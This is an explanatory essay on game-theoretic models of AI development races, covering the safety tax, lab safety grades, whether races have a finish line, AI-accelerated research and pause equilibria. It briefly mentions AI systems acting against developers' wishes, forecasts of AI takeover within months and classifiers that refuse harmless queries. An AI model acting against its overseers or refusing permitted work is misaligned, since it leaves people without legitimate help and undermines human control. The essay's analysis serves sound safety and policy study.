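A model with a single k can also make a dangerous race look perfectly safe, because it can't show which kinds of safety a lab would cut. Suppose a disaster is avoidable only if the winner's AI is both well aligned and secure against theft, and the chance of avoiding it is the alignment level multiplied by the security level. Suppose also that alignment doesn't slow a team down, because it improves the product, while each point of security reduces speed by a full point. If the two teams had to raise or lower both levels together, they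 would choose total safety, because cutting both by 1% would lose about 2% of the value of winning but gain no more speed than cutting security alone. If each team can set the levels separately, it keeps alignment at 1 and cuts security to 0.5, and the risk is 50%. More generally, each kind of safety settles at μ/(ken) with its own k.

### What is known about k

Nobody has measured k in the units the model uses. Doing so would require knowing how much a given precaution reduces the chance of disaster. Gan writes that the productivity of safety research is unknown in the same sense. Researchers have measured some of the costs, though.

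The most direct evidence concerns the "safety tax", the ability a model loses when developers train it to be safe. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained an open reasoning model (one trained to work through problems step by step) on 1,000 examples of how to handle harmful requests. They then measured its accuracy on three sets of hard questions and how often it gave harmful answers.

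- Before the safety training, accuracy averaged 63% and 60% of the answers to harmful questions were harmful.
- After training on examples with long chains of reasoning, accuracy was 56% and harmful answers fell to 31%.
- After training on short, direct refusals, accuracy was 32% and harmful answers fell below 1%.

The first method lowered accuracy by about 0.24 points for each point of harm removed, and the second by about 0.52. That fits the idea that the last precautions reduce ability the most, although the two methods differ in other ways. The loss also varied by model. With long-reasoning examples, a second model lost only one point of accuracy on one of the question sets, and its harmful answers fell by about nine points. A third lost eight points and became slightly more harmful. The training took ten to fifteen minutes on eight chips, so the sacrifice was in ability and hardly at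 all in compute.

These were small experiments on open models, and a lab with more time would probably lose less reasoning ability to safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews ways to reduce this "safety tax", such as freezing the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether the tax can be eliminated. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a sacrifice that safety training "will inevitably" cause. *SAVeR²* (2026), which presents a training method meant to avoid the tax, defines it as whatever drop in reasoning occurs, which could be zero. The second definition is better because the first assumes that the tax is unavoidable.

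Further work can greatly reduce the compute that a model's safeguards use. Anthropic reported that its first classifiers for blocking dangerous requests increased compute use by 23.7% and made its models refuse 0.38% more harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a newer version that refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic and uses a fortieth as much compute as the paper's baseline classifier. That baseline is not the system that added 23.7%, so the two figures can't be combined. In the standard model, labs can't change k, but here a lab lowered it through research.

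The speed lost to safety research is harder to measure. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that a lab could take extra compute for safety from serving customers rather than from capability research. Stronger models would then arrive on the same dates, so k would be zero if we measure it in speed, but customers would get less compute. Taking the compute from research would reduce speed by a smaller proportion than it reduces research compute, because Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute. A lab that cut research from 50% to 45% of its total compute, a 10% reduction in research compute, would slow down by about 5%. Both results depend on Gan's assumption that total compute grows at the same rate whatever the lab does. A lab that needs its customers' money to buy next year's chips would eventually lose speed by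 serving them less.

Some researchers think safety slows AI development a lot. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats safety as a burden and cites the closure of safety teams as evidence that labs are minimising that burden. This evidence is weak, since a lab might close a team because its leaders disagree with the team about the risk, even if safety slows development only a little.

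The insurance paper more usefully distinguishes between kinds of accident. It expects labs in fierce competition to invest considerably in preventing many accidents, because customers notice them, but argues that labs neglect the research needed to prevent rare catastrophes. That suggests k is near zero or negative for everyday failures and positive for the disasters that race models are about. The evidence on refusals and classifiers mostly concerns everyday failures or misuse by customers, so it is much weaker evidence about how much keeping control of a very capable system would slow a lab down.

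### Models with a richer account of safety

The exchange rate can decide whether a policy helps or harms. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model labs that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A lab's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The odds that its AI causes no disaster are

A × (safety compute)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

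A and α describe how well compute produces safety, and a similar exponent, β, describes how well it produces performance. The parameter θ is the model's version of the exchange rate. When θ is positive, stronger systems are harder to make safe. When it is zero, this penalty disappears, and when it is negative, better performance makes safety easier, as it might if customers only buy self-driving cars that are safe.

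Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and every lab doubles its compute for both purposes. The odds of safety rise by 41% if θ = 0, don't change if θ = 1, and fall by 29% if θ = 2. Making compute more expensive for everyone therefore makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 here. A tax on chips could make the race safer or more dangerous, and predicting which requires an estimate of θ.

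Jensen and colleagues also ask which lab a government should subsidise. A large enough subsidy to one lab can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. A smaller subsidy can make things worse. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising a lab improves safety when that lab thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, but often doesn't when it is only somewhat more cautious. They found these patterns by solving the game on a computer for many settings, and haven't proved them in general.

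*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between safety and being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause what the paper calls doom. The standard model also usually predicts that extra teams increase the risk.

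They also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the prize is worth 1, doom is worth −5 to every firm, and the chance of doom is 30%. The winner's expected payoff is 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8, so a firm with no rivals would stay out and get 0. But if a rival is going to reach AGI anyway, a firm that stays out expects −1.5, which is worse than winning. Dziuda said in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that the firms would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate". With these payoffs, AGI has a negative expected value once the chance of doom exceeds one in six, and adding firms raises that chance. The standard model can't represent this situation, because in it somebody always builds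 the AI.

Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it makes doom less likely when there are fewer firms than the critical number and more likely when there are more. Whether cheap compute is dangerous therefore depends on technology in one model and on the number of firms in the other. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain.

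Polborn's earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of players. In its model, players choose how far to push an unsafe activity, and all of them perish if it crosses a threshold that nobody knows. Danger requires at least two competitors, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. Fudenberg and Koh also use a threshold for safety, in a race that unfolds over time. The predicted effect of extra labs can therefore reverse depending on whether safety is modeled as a share of a budget or as a threshold, even though both descriptions sound reasonable.

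### Slower and safer are different choices

In the standard model, being safer always makes a team slower, and nothing else does. Gan's paper on risk ceilings separates safety from speed by modeling when the danger occurs. It uses a hazard rate, the chance per month of a disaster given that none has happened yet. Following Bostrom, Gan divides the hazard into two sources. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in existence. It builds up every month, because the model has more chances to act against its developers' wishes. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes.

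Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both. If h is the state hazard of the current model and j is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, the monthly hazard is

(h + j × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

Adding about 0.69 to the stock S halves the hazard of the current AI model and every later one. The standard race model has no such stock, so a team's safety level reduces the hazard only of the AI that wins the race.

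Suppose a lab plans to reach the next level of capability in 10 months, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a total step hazard of 0.2. The state hazard adds up to 0.1 over that time, so the total hazard is 0.3, which is a 26% chance of disaster. If the lab takes 20 months instead and learns nothing in the extra time, the total hazard rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster to 33%. The slower plan is safer only if what the lab learns in the extra months cuts that 0.4 by more than a quarter.

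A pause is the extreme case. While it lasts there is no step hazard, but the existing models are still there. Gan shows that a short pause, after which the lab resumes the same path, reduces the total hazard by roughly

mA − w

for each month it lasts. Here m is the share of later hazard that a month of research removes, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the current monthly state hazard. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and pausing only prolongs the danger.

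Gan estimates this using an 18-month scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the chance of disaster at full speed at 75%. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause reduces the hazard by about 0.117. The benefit shrinks as models become more dangerous and less of the path remains, and after month 15.9 a pause does harm. Pausing helps until month 16.7 if the lab uses the freed compute for safety research, but only until month 14.8 if all of it goes to customers.

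These dates come from one group's judgments and from a guess at how well safety knowledge carries over to stronger models. Under Gan's basic assumptions, the best time to start a year-long pause is the beginning. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half the early knowledge stops being useful, the best starting date moves to month 9.2. The formula for a month's value is more reliable than the dates, because it shows what a supporter and an opponent of a pause would have to disagree about.

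A lab can also move compute from customers to safety research, which makes it safer without slowing it down, or give all its compute to customers, which slows it down without adding any safety research. A model in which a single number, s, sets both safety and speed can't represent either choice. This matters for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, because a rule that delays new models without checking what labs do with the time may accomplish very little. But Gan's model leaves out competition and represents the rival only by a deadline, so it doesn't show whether labs would choose any of these paths on their own.

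### Do the different kinds of safety move together?

A single number could still be a fair summary if labs that are good at one kind of safety are good at the others. The best available comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June.

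| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
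| xAI | F | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The grades mostly move together, and the same three companies rank highest in every area. If we convert the letter grades to the index's own number scale, any two areas other than current harms have a correlation between 0.85 and 0.97, where 1 would mean they rise and fall exactly in step. One number therefore loses little information about which labs are more careful overall. High grades also don't seem to require being slow, since Anthropic ranks first and also built Mythos, whose hacking ability the index describes as unprecedented.

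Some of this agreement may come from the method. The same seven people graded every area, so a good opinion of a company could have raised all its grades. Many indicators also reward publishing things, which large labs with policy staff do more of. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, the scores don't certify how safely a company's models behave in use. Current harms fits the common ranking least well, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.79, and relies most on tests of the models themselves. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C− for current harms and an F for risk assessment, while Meta did better on risk assessment than on current harms.

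A comparison between companies also can't show how one company changes when competition gets tougher, which is what k is supposed to describe. For that we need to follow the same labs over time, and the evidence shows them strengthening some kinds of safety while weakening others. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks, but had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to danger thresholds. Writing a framework slows a lab very little and pausing slows it a lot, so labs that decided on each kind of safety by how much it slowed them would behave this way.

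## Does an AI race have a finish line?

A lab's willingness to slow down depends on what it would win by finishing first. In the standard model, the finish line is the moment the first team builds AI, and everything a team cares about happens then.

In a winner-take-all model, the size of a lead doesn't affect the payoff. A team that scores 1.01 against a rival's 1.00 collects as much as a team that scores 5. A loser gets the same payoff whether it was a day or ten years behind, so it has no reason to keep working.

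### Three ways to end a race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the first team to build AI takes the whole prize. Other modellers divide the race into rounds. In the game by Han and colleagues, the final prize matters less in longer races, because a prize of 100 adds 20 per step to a five-step race but only 0.2 per step to a 500-step race.

It also matters whether players know which round is the last. If they do, they can cut corners in that round without being punished later. If the race has a chance d of ending after each round, players always expect it to last another 1/d rounds, counting the current one, so they always risk being punished later for cutting corners. At least one experiment with human players ends its races at random.

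A race can also have no end, as in a game by Fudenberg and Koh where profits depend on who is ahead at each moment. A lab that falls behind in such a race loses income until it catches up, but it doesn't lose everything.

A short calculation puts endless races and finish lines on the same scale. Suppose the first lab to reach some level of capability earns a steady income from it. A rival earns nothing until it reaches that level L years later, and from then on earns as much as the leader. If both discount future income at a rate r per year, the share of the prize that depends on being first is

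1 − exp(−rL)

At a discount rate of 10% a year, a lab with a four-month lead gets 3% of the prize's discounted value before its rival catches up. At 50% a year, it gets 15%. To get half the prize at the 10% rate, the lab would have to keep its lead for seven years. A finish line is the limiting case in which the rival never catches up and the leader gets the whole prize.

### How long leads have lasted

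In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition has no finish line. The White House has compared competition with China to the space race, but that race had a clear goal, landing on the Moon, and AI has no equivalent. They also argue that when a leader speeds up, its rivals often do too, because knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, and disclosed little about how it worked. The release still showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

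Rivals can also copy a model by training their own on its answers, which is known as distillation. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic documented more than 16 million exchanges that three Chinese labs had with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But they also point out that leaders in some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, have stayed ahead for decades. They attribute these leads to factories, capital and hands-on manufacturing skill, which are harder to copy than an algorithm.

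Scott Alexander makes a similar case from history in his Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Thomas Edison, Karl Benz and Steve Jobs got rich from electricity, cars and computers, but these technologies didn't change the balance of power between countries, and every developed country now has them. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where being two years behind means having a somewhat worse version.

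The history of the leading labs since 2023 fits this picture. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capability score per model. According to Globaia, a website that charts these scores, the highest score passed from one lab to another 12 times between March 2023 and November 2026, about once every four months. By the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, Google took the lead from OpenAI on 18 November 2025, lost it on 11 December, regained it on 19 February and lost it again on 5 March.

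The last three of those changes were each decided by about one point, while Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model spans about ten points. Epoch AI also found that an eight-point gap corresponded to about four months of progress, so a one-point lead represents roughly two weeks.

A second index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, shows Anthropic ahead more often, but not by much. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first in July 2026, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was first on 1 September. On 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a harder version of the index, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points to 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported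 that Google was first a day later, with 59. By late November Anthropic was first again with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Claude Opus 5.5 led three of the October index's nine tests, and five other models led the other six between them.

Followers are further back. The best evidence concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the strongest of which come mainly from Chinese labs. Estimates of how far they trail the best closed models vary with the test:

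- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May 2026.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking ability and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning.
- The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for hacking ability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
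- *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions nobody can train on.

The last result suggests that public tests make followers look closer to the leader than they are. The new Artificial Analysis index, which relies more on private tests, also suggests this. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on the previous version and trails by 12 on the new one. The best models whose weights are already available trail by 26 on the new version.

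At a 10% discount rate, even a ten-month lag gives a share of only 8% in the calculation above. But the figures cover mostly released models, and a lab could cross a finish line with a model it hasn't released. Frequent changes of leadership also can't rule out a finish line, because the lead can change hands before any lab reaches it. They show only that no lead has yet become self-reinforcing.

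### What self-improvement would change

The main argument for a finish line is that once AI does the research that improves AI, a lab a few weeks ahead could improve faster than its rivals and keep widening its lead. Alexander accepts that this would create a single critical point, but he doubts it will happen while computing power is the limiting resource.

By 2026 AI was measurably speeding up AI research. Staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October studying this at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the lab's progress on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace. According to Globaia, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on its version of Epoch AI's index before October 2025 and about 29 a year since. METR guessed that AI accounts for roughly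 80% of the current speed-up, and saw no clear bottleneck that would stop it from growing over the next year.

Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

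Anthropic also rated how much Claude contributes to 378 kinds of task involved in building its models. Claude led 1% of them in March 2026 and 26% in August, though none was fully automated. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited AI's growing role in building AI when he called on the industry to slow down.

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used, changed its forecasts sharply. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the project's scenario, AI 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts had hardly moved. In November, after METR published its assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress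 1.7 times, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

All six forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. By this they mean an AI so good at research that a lab would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

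These forecasts rest heavily on one assessment of one lab, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. Three writers at Scheme, whose analysis Globaia summarises, note that a single jump in speed fits the data as well as a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. If the true speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times, the writers expect superintelligence around 2030. Informed people still disagree widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many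 sceptics.

Faster research does not by itself make a lead permanent. If the November pace holds, 2027 will bring about two years of progress, measured at the old rate, and a lab four months behind will trail by about eight months of progress. If each advance speeds up the next, the AI Futures Project's model projects four to five years of progress in 2027, and the same four-month lag would equal about a year and a half.

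Arbel and Tokson reply that returns to research usually diminish, and that rivals will catch up soon after their own systems start improving themselves. The second claim is too strong, because a follower on the same growth curve four months later stays four months behind, and the gap in ability widens as long as growth is accelerating. The follower still reaches the same abilities, though. To prevent that, the leader would have to use its lead to stop the rival, which Arbel and Tokson say means conquering the rival, destroying its research or threatening it into permanent submission.

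Leaks would also continue. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Anthropic also seems to worry about leaks, since it told METR that its redactions were meant to avoid speeding up other developers. Self-improvement therefore creates a finish line only if the leader improves fast enough, despite copying, to shut rivals out.

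### What the moratorium model makes of it

Roussel and colleagues model a game in which two states either race or pause, and they represent the dispute as a number, W, the winner's advantage. This W is unrelated to the number of steps in Han's game. It ranges from 0, where a state loses nothing when its rival builds superintelligence safely, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Calculating 1 − exp(−rL) is one way to estimate W from data.

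Two quantities matter besides C, the cost of a catastrophe. The capability gap Δ is the frontrunner's lead, on a scale where racing instead of pausing adds 0.15 to a state's speed, and σ is how much luck affects who wins. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). The 15% risk from racing corresponds to a safety level s of 0.85 and applies only if the racer wins.

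Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let B be 0.15/σ. Rearranging Roussel and colleagues' formulas gives each state two limits on W. It should pause alongside a rival that pauses if

W ≤ (1 + C)(1 − s) / (q(1 − exp(−B)))

and should pause even against a rival that races if

W ≤ (1 + C)(1 − s) / (qs(exp(B) − 1))

Both limits rise with the cost and the risk of a catastrophe, and fall as the rival becomes more likely to win. With C = 1 and σ = 0.1, they produce these stable outcomes:

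| Frontrunner's lead (Δ) | Both pause | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Only the laggard races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | W below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.77 | never | above 0.77 |
| 0.1 | W below 0.38 | 0.38 to 0.53 | never | above 0.53 |
| 0.2 | W below 0.44 | never | 0.44 to 0.85 | above 0.85 |
| 0.3 | W below 0.41 | never | above 0.41 | never |

Roussel and colleagues say that racing dominates when the two states are nearly level. In their formulas, a mutual race is hardest to avoid when the lead is about 0.13, just under the speed that racing adds, rather than when the states are exactly level. At that lead, the laggard can overtake by racing, and both states race whenever W is above 0.49. With a lead of 0.3, the frontrunner can pause whatever the laggard does. If the laggard then races, it wins only 18% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe is about 3%, compared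 with 15% when both race.

If leads are worth only the 3% to 15% from the earlier calculation, both states pause at every lead in the table. Racing requires a much larger W, which Roussel and colleagues don't estimate. They collect opinion polls, expert statements and government actions to argue that people increasingly see C as high, but they assume W is 1 or 0.7 in their charts.

The word "pause" also doesn't fit what the model describes. In the formulas, two pausing states still compete, and one of them still builds superintelligence and collects the prize. Only the risk is removed. The paper presents σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but since one state always wins, σ measures only how unpredictable the winner is. The model therefore supports careful development by both states better than it supports a moratorium, during which nobody would win anything.

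Self-improvement would probably raise the risk of racing as well as W. Alexander argues that if an AI can leap far ahead overnight, its developers have no chance to correct it on the way, so winning matters most when the winner is least likely to control what it has built. Suppose two equal states face W = 1 and C = 1, and racing still adds 0.15 to speed. Under the formulas, both race if the risk from racing is 15%. Above 19%, a mutual pause becomes stable. Above 47%, each state does better to pause even if the other races. Someone who believes in a finish line because of runaway self-improvement may thus have less reason to race than someone who expects a slower and safer finish.

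Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, also distinguishes people building AI very fast from a situation in which going fast is the best selfish move. Chess champions can play chess at a tournament that only gives prizes for checkers, and their enthusiasm won't change the prizes. Similarly, the labs' speed is poor evidence that W is high.

### If the line is uncertain or absent

Nobody knows whether a finish line exists, but the states in this model can still choose by using the expected value of W, because their payoffs change in proportion to W. Suppose a state thinks that W is 1 if there is a finish line and 0.03 if there isn't, and that its own choice doesn't affect which is true. Under the assumptions of the table, two equal states both pause if they put the chance of a finish line below about 18%, and both race if they put it above about 76%. In between, the result depends on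 trust. With a lead of 0.1, those limits move to 36% and 51%, so a modest change of opinion could take both states from pausing to racing. Forecasts like those of the AI Futures Project could have that effect, although powerful AI could arrive early without giving whoever builds it a permanent lead.

The prediction that hostility makes a race more dangerous holds even without a finish line, because a lab that falls behind still loses something. But the predicted size of the danger no longer holds. In the earlier example of two labs with μ = 1, no information and e = 1, the risk was 50%. If losing is only 3% as bad as a disaster, both labs choose total safety. Adding labs makes little difference, since it would take more than 33 before any of them chose less than total safety.

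The claim that close races are the most dangerous depends more directly on there being a finish line. A tiny lead is worth taking from a rival when it decides the whole race, as it does in the public-information version of the model. When a lab's income depends on its position and positions change every few months, overtaking a rival by one point gives it about two weeks of advantage.

A company can face a finish line even where a country doesn't, because it can run out of money. A lab with computing commitments as large as Anthropic's may not survive if customers prefer a rival for several months. W could be close to 1 for its shareholders while it is close to 0 for the United States. A race model that uses the same W for labs and governments would then overstate what a country gains by racing, or understate its labs' incentive to race.

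## Can only the winner cause a disaster?

A lab that is losing a race can still do harm, but the standard model rules this out. Armstrong and colleagues say in a footnote that "only the winning team" can cause the disaster, because "if another team gets a disastrous AI first by taking lower precautions", that team has won the race.

Under this rule, a losing team's recklessness matters only if it tempts the leader to cut corners too. The rule also means that teams can build and test ever stronger systems during the race without causing accidents. Bova and colleagues, restating the game, write that the risk of disaster arises once the race has ended.

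### A version in which either team can fail

We can see how much depends on the footnote by changing it. Take the no-information game with two teams, and suppose that the world escapes disaster only if both teams' AIs work. If team i wins with probability p_i, its expected payoff is

U_i = s_i × s_j × (1 − e(1 − p_i))

The product of the first two factors is the chance that neither AI fails. The bracket averages what the team gets from winning (1) and from losing (1 − e).

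Suppose both teams choose s, and one of them trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, as before, and winning instead of losing is worth e if both AIs work, which happens with probability s². So it gains εes²/μ. But the chance that both AIs work falls by εs, and that costs the team its average payoff of 1 − e/2. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

s = μ(1 − e/2)/e

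with total safety whenever the formula reaches 1. The standard formula for two teams is μ/(2e), so each team is now 2 − e times as careful.

At μ = 1 and e = 1 that factor is 1. Each team still picks 0.5, but there are now two AIs that can fail, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. At μ = 0.55 and e = 0.5 each team raises its safety from 0.55 to 0.825, and the risk falls from 45% to about 32%. With μ fixed at 1, the two versions compare like this:

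| Enmity | Safety, only the winner can fail | Risk | Safety, either team can fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 17% | 1 | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 29% | 0.93 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 38% | 0.75 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 44% | 0.61 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 75% |

Whether this change raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on enmity, which affects how much a team cares about the outcome when it loses. In the standard model, a team that skimps on safety and then loses the race does itself no harm. In this version, its AI can still ruin a world in which the rival won. A team with low enmity values that world almost as much as one in which it wins, so it takes more care. A team with e = 1 doesn't value that world at all, so it behaves as before while the number of possible failures doubles. At μ = 1, the extra care and the extra possible failures cancel out at an enmity of about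 0.76.

Direct calculation confirms the equilibrium. If e = 1, μ = 1 and the rival chooses s = 0.5, a team's expected payoff is 0.125 at s = 0.5, 0.119 at s = 0.4 and 0.122 at s = 0.6. However, the formula does not always give an equilibrium. At e = 0.5 and μ = 0.4 it gives s = 0.6, but a team would then do better to choose total safety and let the rival win. The changed game also has a second equilibrium, absent from the standard game, in which neither team takes any precautions. If each team expects the other to take none, disaster is certain whatever it does, so it has no reason to be careful.

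With n teams the formula becomes μ(1 − e + e/n)/e. For five teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, the risk rises from 60% in the standard model to 99%. At e = 0.5 it falls from 20% to zero, and it stays at zero with fifty teams, where the standard model gives 92%. So the claim that extra teams always add danger in the no-information game holds only if losers are harmless. The zero-risk result is fragile in practice, because it requires all fifty teams to have low enmity and to understand the consequences of their own failure.

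### Where other models put the danger

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms advance over time while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment, even during a pause, and permanently end both firms' profits. Only the higher of the two capabilities counts, so a firm that is behind adds nothing to the danger. In the pattern of play that they call pacing, the follower races at full speed until it catches up, which adds no danger in the model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also has a hazard that firms share, and it separates the harm a firm imposes on its rival from the other reasons for racing.

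In the model by Jensen and colleagues, each lab's spending on safety determines the chance that its own AI fails. In the evolutionary game by Han and colleagues, a disaster usually ruins only the player who cut corners. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar game, taken from Domingos and Han, in which companies choose between safe development at speed 1 and unsafe development at speed 1.5. When the race ends, only the winner or tied winners can suffer a setback. The chance of a setback depends on how often that company chose unsafe development, and it affects no one else.

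Even if only the winner can cause a disaster, teams behave differently depending on whether it harms everyone or just the winner. Suppose it ruins only the winner, and the loser collects 1 − e regardless. A team that lowers its safety by ε now gains ε(s − (1 − e))/μ and loses ε/2, so s = μ/2 + 1 − e. At μ = 0.55 and e = 0.5, the teams choose 0.775, against 0.55 in the standard model, where the disaster is shared. The disaster is equally bad for the winner in both versions, but teams take more care when it is private because the winner's carelessness can't hurt the loser, which makes losing less bad and the race less fierce.

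### The "suicide region"

The finance scholar David Tan takes this logic to its extreme in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper from December 2025 that he revised in May 2026. Two players can each deploy AGI, and the first to do so ends the game. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is aligned and yields a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S, which Tan expects to be near zero. Otherwise both players suffer a ruinous loss D. The payoffs are

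- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected ruin, (1 − π)D, appears in the payoffs for both leading and following, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), whatever the size of D. Tan concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from moving first.

With the made-up values I = 1, π = 0.8, D = 10 and S = 0, leading is better than following when the prize V is worth more than 1.25, but deploying has a positive expected value only when V is more than 3.75. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If V = 3, the leader expects −0.6 and the follower −2, so both players rush to deploy even though each expects a loss. Doubling D leaves the lower threshold at 1.25 and raises the upper one to 6.25, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger. (One of the paper's propositions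 subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but the conclusion holds.) Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found the same kind of trap in a race with many firms.

Tan predicts from this that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes everyone more afraid of AI, would raise D and therefore change nothing by itself. It would even speed up the race if each player thinks itself the more careful one, because the two ruin terms would no longer cancel. Leading would then be worth an extra D(π_self − π_rival), which Tan calls the saviour premium. If a player puts its own chance of success at 0.85 and its rival's at 0.75, with D = 10 and I = 1, the premium is 1. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy for any prize, however small.

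Tan's remedies change the payoffs. One is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to equal twice D to make players wait as long as their joint interest requires, and Tan admits that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe. Another is to share the prize. With the numbers above, giving the loser 40% of it would raise the threshold for moving first from 1.25 to 6.25, the level at which deployment is worthwhile for the two players together.

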